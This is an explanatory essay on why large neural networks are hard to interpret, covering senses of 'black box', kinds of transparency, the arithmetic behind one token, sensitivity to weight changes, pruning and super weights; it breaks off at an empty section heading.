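# Why large neural networks are hard for people to understand

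## What a trained network contains and what "black box" means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph or a list of numbers for each word in a question. The network performs a long series of multiplications and additions and produces other numbers, which an ordinary computer program turns into a label or a piece of text. The chatbots GPT and Claude run on networks like this. An automatic procedure called training set their constants by making small corrections over a huge number of examples, so nobody at the companies that make them chose the values.

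Someone with a copy of a trained neural network can read every constant in it and record every intermediate result, yet nobody can fully explain why it gives the answers it does. People usually call such a network a "black box" and attribute the difficulty to size, since it has billions of constants and no one can take in that many. This explanation is plausible and may be right, but it combines several claims that need separate evidence. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the constants do.

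### From input to output

The constants are the network's parameters, or weights. Large language models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). The network uses them in units called neurons, which only loosely resemble biological ones. A neuron receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and one more constant (the bias, also a parameter), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

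*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives an example of a neuron with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The sum of the weighted inputs plus the bias is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to the range between 0 and 1, then turns 0.87 into 0.70. A more common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, so 0.87 would stay 0.87. The value a neuron takes on a particular input is its activation, which varies with the input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

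Without the nonlinear step, a network with a hundred layers could do no more than a network with one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the one before as its input. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the layers between input and output are called hidden because the training examples give the right output for each input but not the right values for these layers. No person assigns what those values come to represent.

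A forward pass is one complete computation from input to output. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each forward pass ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. In another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, six candidates score 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Softmax gives the fifth candidate a probability of 74 percent and the fourth, which has the second-highest score, 10 percent. A program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass.

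### A network with nine parameters

Here is an entire neural network:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

*Deep Feedforward Networks* uses a network with nine parameters to compute "exclusive or", the function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer with two neurons. The four weights on the inputs are all 1. The hidden neurons have biases of 0 and −1, the weights on their activations are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0.

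| x1 | x2 | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No purely linear model can do this. The best one, measured by squared error, outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

A person can understand this network completely. On inputs of 0 and 1, the first hidden neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and the second is positive only when both inputs are 1. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are 1. A person can also predict outputs for inputs that aren't in the table, because the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, s. The output is zero when s is zero or less, rises in a straight line to 1 at s = 1, then falls in a straight line forever, passing zero at s = 2. So a person can tell without running the network that inputs of 1.5 and 1.5 will give −1, even though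 nobody designed it for such inputs. This is about as good as understanding gets, so it is a useful standard for larger networks.

The small network also shows how training works. Suppose the last weight were −1 instead of −2. On the input (1, 1), the output would be 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. The loss is a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right ones. Here it is the square of the error, which is 1. Calculus gives the slope, which is how fast the loss would grow if the weight were raised slightly, and here it is 2. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step of one tenth of the slope, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, the output drops to 0.8, and the loss drops to 0.64. After ten such steps, the weight is about −1.89.

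Training a large network starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them at once to reduce the loss. For a language model, the right answer is the token that came next in an existing text, and the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. Quanta Magazine puts the number of such predictions in the trillions.

Somebody picked the nine numbers above by hand. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not find such a clean solution, though it could find other weights that work equally well. For instance, multiplying the first hidden neuron's input weights by three and dividing its output weight by three leaves the network's output unchanged, as does swapping neurons within a layer. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) notes that reordering alone gives a layer of ten neurons more than 3.5 million equivalent versions,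 so even telling whether two networks compute the same function can be hard. A trained copy of the nine-parameter network might therefore have messy weights and still compute something very simple.

### What people mean by "black box"

The phrase "black box" came from the radar laboratories of the Second World War. In engineering, it means a device known only by its inputs and outputs. This describes a network that people can use only through a company's website. But people also call a network a black box when anyone can download its weights, so they must mean something else in that case.

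In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system can be opaque. A company or government may keep it secret. The people it affects may lack the training to read code and mathematics, so disclosing the details would not help them. Or the opacity may come from how machine learning works at a useful scale, which affects even a specialist who has the code, the weights and plenty of time. Disclosure solves the first problem and education or a hired expert solves the second, but none of these solves the third.

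Policy documents tend to blur the difference between lacking access to a system and not understanding it. The US Senate's Roadmap for AI Policy, in a passage that Dean W. Ball quotes in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, raises the concern that "black box" systems make it hard to tell whether companies obey the law, and lists transparency, explainability and testing side by side as possible requirements. A law that makes a company hand over its weights can't make anyone able to explain them. From here on, "opacity" means that even specialists with full access to a system do not understand how it works.

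The opposite of a black box is harder to define than it sounds. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found researchers calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability is the strictest notion of transparency. A model has it if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. An engineer who would allow an afternoon and one who would allow a month will still agree that a network with a billion weights fails the test. Lipton also points out that simulatability depends on a model's size, whatever its type. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no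 questions), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Because each case follows a single path through a tree, even an enormous tree can make each prediction with little work, so Lipton suggests that the size of the model and the work needed for one prediction may need separate treatment.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might pick out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too readily, even in linear models, where each weight seems to give the strength of one association. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

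For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no such proof for deep networks, and Lipton adds that nobody can guarantee in advance that the procedure will work on a new problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three headings but redefines this one to require that the path from input to output be open to scrutiny. Every network with published weights meets that definition, but no large network meets Lipton's.

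The nine-parameter network is simulatable and decomposable. It would still fail Lipton's third test if gradient descent set its weights, because the result would depend on the random starting weights. So a finished network can be clear even when the process that produced it is not. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already offered a more general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), with simulations of physical and social systems in mind. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps needed to know and justify the result. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. Opacity on this account is relative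 to a person, since one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that it also comes in degrees, which seems right for networks, where someone may understand one operation well and the next not at all.

Whether a large network is essentially opaque to human beings depends on what counts as "relevant". If every multiplication in a forward pass is relevant, the network is opaque. But people rarely demand that much detail before saying they understand something else. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape, with no sign in it of turbulence or temperature. Humphreys uses this to show how far the details of a simulation are from human grasp. The example is also encouraging, because physicists did find temperature, and nobody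 has to follow the molecules to know when the water will boil. Whether anything in a neural network plays the part of temperature is an empirical question.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish prediction opacity, which is ignorance of which real-world patterns the trained network encodes, from learning opacity, which is ignorance of how the weights came to change as they did during training. Learning opacity affects even designers who can watch the whole process, which Stein and Raidl attribute to training being a complex dynamical system. Søgaard makes a similar distinction between "inference-opacity", when experts can't say why in general a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and "training-opacity", when they can't say how the training data led to the parameters. A model can have the first without the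 second. Søgaard's example is a very large Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that scores a text by the words in it. Its training is clear because anyone can recompute any one of its parameters from the training data by counting, but Søgaard considers its predictions opaque when it has a billion parameters.

### The argument in premises

The case for calling a large network a black box in the specialist's sense goes like this:

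1. Producing one answer takes more arithmetic than any person can follow.
2. Nobody can foresee what a small change to the weights will do to the network's behaviour.
3. Nobody can foresee what a small change to the input will do to the output.
4. The values in the hidden layers do not show what they stand for.

Therefore, people cannot understand the network.

According to premises 1 and 4, a large network is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Premises 2 and 3 concern sensitivity to changes in parameters and inputs. Lipton's list doesn't include these, but they belong here because someone who understands a machine can usually predict what will happen if they tamper with it or give it unusual input, as anyone can with the nine-parameter network.

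All four premises can be tested, at least in part, but even if they are true, it isn't clear that the conclusion follows. Popular versions of the argument rely mostly on premise 1. Søgaard thinks size is enough for inference-opacity, and tests this by adding a suspect property to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether it becomes opaque. Nonlinearity doesn't have this effect, because small decision trees are nonlinear and easy to follow (Søgaard compares ReLU to a simple tax system). A Naive Bayes classifier, however, becomes opaque as its input grows. When it labels a short film review positive, a person can explain that eight particular words outweighed four others, but nobody can keep all the reasons in mind when there are thousands of words on each side.

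That shows that a big model is not simulatable, but it is more doubtful that it shows people don't understand the model. A telephone directory has far more entries than anyone can remember, yet people understand it because every entry means the same sort of thing. The giant Naive Bayes classifier is similar, because "add up the scores of the words" is a short and accurate account of what it does, however many scores there are. A neural network is harder to understand only if it has no such account. Premise 4 matters here because a short account needs terms, and the hidden layers are the obvious place to look for them. If premise 1 held without premise 4, the network would be large, but people could still describe it. The argument also needs an assumption missing from its four premises, that no description coarser than the arithmetic is accurate enough to predict and explain what the network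 does.

James Henry, who blogs about interpretability and describes himself as an armchair researcher, attended a university event in November 2026 where a speaker showed a slide that read, "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) agrees with the second half and objects to the first. He thinks the slide merges two claims, that people can't look inside and that they don't yet fully understand what they see there. Only the second is true for someone who has the weights, and incomplete understanding is normal in a young field. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does, but Henry doesn't think that makes the worm a black box.

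The objection is sound but incomplete. "Nobody could explain this" is a stronger claim than "nobody has explained this", and only human limits of the kind behind premise 1 directly support it. However, the worm example suggests that being able to look inside helps less than one might hope, since four decades have not been enough to settle what its 302 neurons do. Researchers do have far better access to a trained network. A wiring diagram gives the connections, whereas Quanta Magazine compares what they have for a language model to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. They can also change any weight or activation and watch the effect. Even so, Quanta reports that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

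Ball defends the strong conclusion, or something close to it. Ball argues that neural networks, like markets and living things, are grown more than designed, and that people may never explain them perfectly even though researchers can measure everything inside them exactly. The argument borrows the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. If a large network is like that throughout, then the missing assumption is true and the coarser description does not exist.

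But irreducibility has to be shown for each system, and neither the number of parameters nor the fact that they came from training is enough to show it. The nine-parameter network has a shortcut (add the inputs and look at the sum), and it would still have one if gradient descent had found a messier version. Language models appear to have at least a few shortcuts. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have identified procedures by which models retrieve relevant words from earlier in a sentence or do simple arithmetic. Ball expects more such findings but thinks part of the network will remain unexplained. That claim is much weaker than saying people cannot understand the network, and it is harder to refute.

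## How much arithmetic a single answer takes

Premise 1 is the easiest of the four to check, because the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass follows almost directly from the number of weights.

### Two operations per weight

Each weight in a neuron requires one multiplication and one addition. The nine-parameter network has six weights and three biases. Its two hidden neurons and its output neuron each do two multiplications and two additions (counting the bias), for a total of twelve operations, or two per weight, not counting the two ReLU steps. In a large network, biases and nonlinear steps are such a small part of the work that people usually ignore them and estimate the number of operations as twice the number of parameters.

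A forward pass through a transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes about two operations per parameter for each token, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same rule for many other kinds of layer, as long as the network doesn't reuse its parameters. Many image networks slide one small set of parameters across the whole picture, so they do far more than two operations per parameter.

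Kaplan and colleagues exclude the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers from N, because their results follow cleaner patterns without it. Looking up a row of the table takes almost no arithmetic, but a language model also needs a lot of arithmetic to score every token in its vocabulary at the end of each pass. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) estimates that omitting this step undercounts the arithmetic by roughly 10 percent for larger models and 90 percent for small ones. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses the same table for looking up tokens and scoring them, so doubling its full count of 124 million parameters gives about the right number of operations, 248 million.

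The rule leaves out part of the arithmetic in attention, the step in which a transformer brings in information from earlier in the text. In each layer, the network compares a list of numbers for the current token with a list for every earlier token, then adds up a further set of lists in proportion to how well each one matched. This multiplies activations by other activations, so it involves no extra weights, and the amount of arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Averaged over a text, it comes to about 2 × layers × length × width operations per token, where width is the number of values the network carries from layer to layer for each token. In a standard transformer, the weights in the layers account for about 24 × layers × width² operations per token, so the two amounts are equal when the number of tokens in the text is about twelve times the width. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and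 a width of 768, and it can take in at most 1,024 tokens. A text of that length adds only about 19 million operations per token.

### The same work by hand

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person doing one operation a second, day and night and without a mistake, would take about 8 years to compute one token from GPT-2 small.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rule applies to the active parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it 93 days behind the leading proprietary models as of December 3.

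| Model | Parameters used per token | Operations per token | Years per token | Years for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 248 million | 8 | 3,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 billion | 4,400 | 2.2 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 64 billion | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 208 billion | 6,600 | 3.3 million |

Five hundred tokens is about a page of text. The last column assumes that the person saves and reuses the intermediate results for earlier tokens. Its figures are too low for a real conversation, because the model also has to process the question. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page says that K3 always "thinks" before it answers, which takes more tokens.

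Longer texts take more arithmetic per token. K3 can take in about a million tokens. If all 93 of its layers used full attention at the model's width of 7,168, a text that long would add about 1.4 trillion operations per token, nearly seven times as many as the active weights require. Moonshot AI uses full attention in only 24 of those layers and a variant that needs less computation in the other 69.

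The table also shows that the arithmetic behind one answer need not grow in proportion to a model's size, as Lipton suggested for decision trees. Kimi K2 has 14 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B but needs less than half the arithmetic. Reading Kimi K2's trillion parameters aloud at one a second would still take about 31,700 years.

### What the numbers rule out

No large language model is simulatable. A person working without sleep could step through one token of a network with about 1.3 million weights in a month, or one with 1.3 billion weights in an 80-year lifetime. Adding people doesn't make a model simulatable. A thousand people could finish the arithmetic for one token of K3.1 Pro in under seven years, but none of them would have followed the whole calculation.

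Even someone who had time to do all the arithmetic might not understand the model. After eight years of correct sums, the person working through GPT-2 small would know that the most probable next token was, say, "Paris". A researcher can get the same information from a computer almost at once, by recording every activation, and still not know why the answer was "Paris". Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, concludes that parameters and activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation.

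A person may not need to follow every step of a computation to understand it, as sorting shows. One common method splits a list of names in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front names comes earlier in the alphabet. For a billion names this takes around 30 billion comparisons, or 950 years at one a second. That is over a hundred times as long as the arithmetic for one token of GPT-2 small would take at the same rate, but people don't generally consider the sorting program a black box. The description of the method is short and covers every step, and a person can use it to prove that any list of names will come out in order.

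A forward pass can also be described briefly as multiplying, adding, applying the nonlinear function, and repeating. This description covers every step, but it is equally true of a network with random weights that produces gibberish, so it doesn't imply the answer "Paris". Keller and Eisenmann (2026) similarly write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective are all well understood, yet people fail to predict what the models can do. Keller and Eisenmann attribute this failure to the billions of automatically tuned parameters. People lack a description that is short but specific enough to imply this network's behaviour.

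In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gives a small example of what a formula adds to a table of answers. He counts the handshakes when n justices of the US Supreme Court all shake hands with one another. A table can list the answers for every n from 0 to 9. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same answers, but it also shows where they come from, and it still works if Congress adds a tenth justice, when there would be 45 handshakes. A network with billions of parameters could be like this table, with a formula that nobody has found yet, or it could be a table that no formula fits.

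Having more parameters makes a network harder to explain only if the extra parameters contain something the explanation needs to cover. Explaining how to sort two billion names takes no longer than explaining how to sort one billion. Sarkar argues that explanations of larger models have to leave more out, because people can absorb only so much before an explanation overwhelms them. But Sarkar partly concedes that size alone doesn't settle the matter, pointing to fluid dynamics, where equations that ignore individual particles describe a flow quite well.

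Compressing the file that stores a network's weights doesn't make the network easier to understand either. Moonshot AI stores each of K3's 2.8 trillion weights in four bits instead of the more usual sixteen, which reduces the file from about 5.6 terabytes to 1.4.

### Is there a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a programmer can use fewer than a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture (how the layers connect), the objective (the loss that training should reduce) and the learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). Researchers understand these well enough to teach them and to build new variants. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog.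 They think that understanding requires compactness, at least so far, and that the trained weights may not have a compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found a compact way to judge a Go position, despite many books on the subject. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would also improve a player's game. They expect a network that plays Go well to be as complicated as Go.

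Recognising objects may be even worse, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A network that matches a person's knowledge of thousands of kinds of object has to store such facts somewhere, and a description that left them out would describe a network that performs worse. Norvig's essay gives a small example of the same trade-off. On English text, "I before E" is right 79 percent of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 percent. Norvig says statistics on four-letter sequences could be ten times more accurate but would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

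The argument from balloons is convincing about how long a full description must be, but less so about whether people could understand it. An encyclopedia is hard to compress for the same reason, yet people understand it because they can look up "balloon" and read the entry. A network made of a simple procedure and an enormous store of legible facts would be understandable in the same way. Real networks may be hard to understand because no one can find or read their equivalent of entries, which is premise 4 and has little to do with size.

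Some of Lillicrap and Kording's own evidence suggests that something other than length makes networks hard to understand. They report that researchers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters. A person could read that many numbers aloud in 28 hours. Yet Lillicrap and Kording add that the compressed networks aren't understandable in any meaningful sense, and neither are the much simpler ones that recognise handwritten digits.

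The training recipe is compact only if the training data don't count. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2*, or more than fifteen for each parameter, so the code and data together are much longer than the weights they produced. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a form that another person would grasp. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) also calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact", but suggests that the weights might be described more compactly. Only certain sets of weights make a network perform well, and if researchers could find out what those sets have in common, they would have a shorter description.

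Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a few quantities can stand in for all this detail, as temperature and pressure do for the atoms of a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and keep traces of its whole history. Their argument is about brains, but training also leaves traces in each weight of a network. This is a good reason not to assume that such quantities exist for networks, but it doesn't prove that there are none, and Lillicrap and Kording don't claim that it does. They accept that rough descriptions could be useful for simple tasks such as eye movements, and that someone may one day invent a language in which people could write a good network directly, without training. They also suggest looking for a proof that understanding is impossible.

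### Studying a model too large to read

Norvig was more optimistic about large models, and he used the same example of a gas to explain why. His essay replied to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had complained at an MIT symposium in 2011 about researchers who build statistical models of language without trying to understand what they model. Norvig agreed that nobody can understand billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time. But people can study the model's properties, such as where it succeeds and fails and how well it learns as it gets more data. The ideal gas law leaves out the motions of individual molecules, yet it still gives good predictions and provides insight that those motions would not.

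Researchers have since found regularities of this kind in language models. Kaplan and colleagues, who supplied the rule for counting operations, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting the token tables) and found that the loss falls smoothly as models grow. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. At a fixed size, making the network deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly changes the loss. So a person can predict how well a model will do on average from a few quantities, without examining its weights, much as someone can predict the pressure in a tank.

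This shows that people can know something useful about a model they can't read, but it doesn't explain any particular answer. The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, quotes Norvig's remark with approval but objects that people can inspect a model's behaviour from outside without knowing what causes it. The scaling law has this limit. It predicts that doubling a model's size will lower its loss by about 5 percent, but not which questions the larger model will newly get right or why it will still get a particular question wrong.

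## What happens when a few weights are changed

According to premise 2, nobody can predict how a small change to the weights will affect the network's behaviour. With some care, a person can predict this for the nine-parameter network.

The second hidden neuron has a bias of −1. Raising it to −0.9 increases the neuron's activation on the input (1, 1) from 1 to 1.1, and because its output weight is −2, the output drops from 0 to −0.2. On (1, 0), the activation goes from 0 to 0.1, so the output drops from 1 to 0.8. On (0, 0), the neuron's sum is still negative, so ReLU still turns it into zero and the output stays at 0. Lowering the bias to −1.1 reverses the effect on (1, 1), where the output rises to 0.2, but not on (1, 0), where the output stays at 1 because the activation was already zero and can't go lower.

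Now suppose someone also changes the neuron's output weight from −2 to −2.1. Alone, this change lowers the output on (1, 1) by 0.1, and the higher bias alone lowers it by 0.2. Together they lower it by 0.31, slightly more than the sum of 0.3, because the new weight multiplies the new activation, and 2.1 × 1.1 is 2.31, compared with 2 × 1 before either change.

| Change | Output on (0, 0) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) |
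|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias −0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bias −1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Output weight −2.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Bias −0.9 and output weight −2.1 | 0 | 0.79 | −0.31 |

The effect of changing one weight depends on the input and on the other weights. A person can keep track of these dependencies in a network with nine parameters.

### Slopes and interactions

For a network of any size, a standard formula from calculus approximates the effect of changing the weights by small amounts δ:

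f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and f is any quantity that depends on them, such as an output or the loss. Each gᵢ is the slope of f with respect to weight i, and together these slopes form the gradient. Each Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The square table of these values is the Hessian.

In the example, on the input (1, 1), the slope for the bias is −2 and the slope for the output weight is 1. The changes are +0.1 and −0.1, so the gradient term is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.30. The Hessian entry for this pair of weights is 1 and appears twice in the sum, so it adds ½ × 2 × 1 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01. The total is −0.31, which is exactly the change in the output. The formula assumes a smooth function, so it doesn't work on (1, 0), where the second neuron is at the corner of its ReLU.

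Getting the gradient takes little compute. Training computes it at every step, and one computation gives the slopes for all the weights. If a change is small enough, the gradient is enough to predict its effect on a particular output. But it can be hard to say in advance how small the change must be, because that depends on the interactions between weights, which differ from one input to the next. A network with n weights has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of weights, which is 36 pairs for the nine-parameter network and about 7.7 quadrillion for GPT-2 small. Reading aloud the interaction for every pair in GPT-2 small, at one a second, would take about 240 million years.

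The number of pairs of weights grows with the square of the number of weights, so doubling a network's size roughly quadruples the number of pairs. People might still be able to predict the effects of a change, since most of the interactions between weights could be close to zero. Researchers have had to measure the interactions to find out.

### Steep directions and flat ones

At the end of successful training, small changes to the weights in any direction hardly reduce the average loss further, so the gradient of the loss is close to zero and the Hessian term matters most. For any network, the Hessian defines a set of directions, each a particular mixture of changes to the weights, that don't interact with one another. Each direction has a curvature, called an eigenvalue and written λ. Moving the weights a distance t in that direction raises the loss by about ½λt². A move of 0.1 therefore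 raises the loss by about 0.5 if λ is 100, but by only about 0.000005 if λ is 0.001.

The nine-parameter network has perfectly flat directions. For example, its first hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing any output. But raising the second neuron's bias by 0.1 raises the average squared error over the four inputs from 0 to 0.03.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues examined the Hessian eigenvalues of small trained networks. Nearly all were close to zero, and a few were much larger. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao extended this work to networks that recognise photographs in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019). The full Hessian of such a network is too large to store, but a computer can multiply it by a list of numbers without storing it, and repeating this gives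 a good estimate of how the eigenvalues are spread. They again found a few large, isolated eigenvalues, and the gradient during training pointed mostly along the corresponding directions. These effects almost disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, so a network's design affects how uneven its sensitivity to weight changes is.

The flat directions make the effect of a random change quite predictable. If 10 directions out of a million are steep, on average only 1/100,000 of a random change's squared length lies along them, so the average loss should hardly change. Premise 2 is therefore false if "a small change" means a random one and "behaviour" means average performance.

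Neither condition holds in many of the cases people care about. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so a change could ruin one answer in a million without visibly changing the loss. People who change weights on purpose also don't choose the changes at random.

### Rounding and pruning

Rounding tests how well a network tolerates changes to almost all of its weights at once. Storing each weight in four bits leaves only sixteen possible values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights, yet companies such as Moonshot AI release capable models in this form. One reason it works is that the errors partly cancel. If a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs and each contributes an independent random error, the total error is typically about 64 times (the square root of 4,096) the size of a single error, rather than 4,096 times.

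Pruning is more drastic, because it sets weights to zero or deletes them. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 17 means that the model's predictions of the next token are as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. According to earlier work cited in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), researchers can remove 30 to 50 percent of a language model's weights without retraining before performance collapses.

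The damage from removing weights depends a lot on which ones are removed. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared several ways of choosing them. Removing the smallest weights consistently did the most damage, although it sounds like the safest option. Two more careful methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, kept perplexity close to the original for most models. Wanda also considers how large the inputs to each weight usually are, since a small weight on a large input can matter. But Wanda raised the perplexity of one model, Falcon 7B, from 19.93 to 85.68. Even the specialists who ran the test called this surprising.

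Models tolerate the removal of whole layers less well. *PIP* (2025) tested this on OPT, a family of language models from Meta:

| Model | Perplexity before | After removing 12.5% | After removing about 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 98.9 |
| OPT-2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 35.3 |

The larger models lose less performance when damaged, which suggests that more weights can make a network less sensitive to damage. Retraining also helps. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed layers from language models and then trained what remained to represent the meaning of texts. The models lost little performance with 30 to 50 percent removed, but performed much worse once they had fewer than about a billion parameters.

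### When one weight matters

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues showed that removing a single weight, which they called a super weight, can destroy a language model's ability to write text. A super weight produces an extremely large activation early in the network, and later layers carry it forward regardless of the text's subject. The researchers could find these weights by looking for such activations in a single forward pass.

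In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models, setting to zero the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it went from 9.59 to 42,024. OLMo's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the damaged model predicted text little better than picking tokens at random would. Its score on a multiple-choice science test only fell from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The test has four options per question, and the model only had to give the right one a higher probability than the other three, even if all four probabilities were low.

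The spikes are also consistent. When Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. They conclude that super weights are a structural property of the model. They also conclude that the collapse doesn't happen in all language models, because they found no effect in five others. Their test doesn't fully support this second conclusion, because in those five models they removed the weights with the largest values without looking for activation spikes. The result shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but those models may still have super weights elsewhere.

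A weight's importance is also a poor guide to whether it is worth training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest, its science score fell from 61 percent to 26 percent, about the same as guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised the score to 64 percent.

Other weights can sometimes make up for the loss of a super weight. In *Superweight Surgery*, an independent researcher reports that adjusting a single row of other weights repaired much of the damage to OLMo-1B. So a weight may be indispensable only while the other weights stay the same.

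Super weights seriously undermine the claim that a network's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights. But researchers who know about the spikes can still predict which weights will wreck the model if changed, and roughly how badly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

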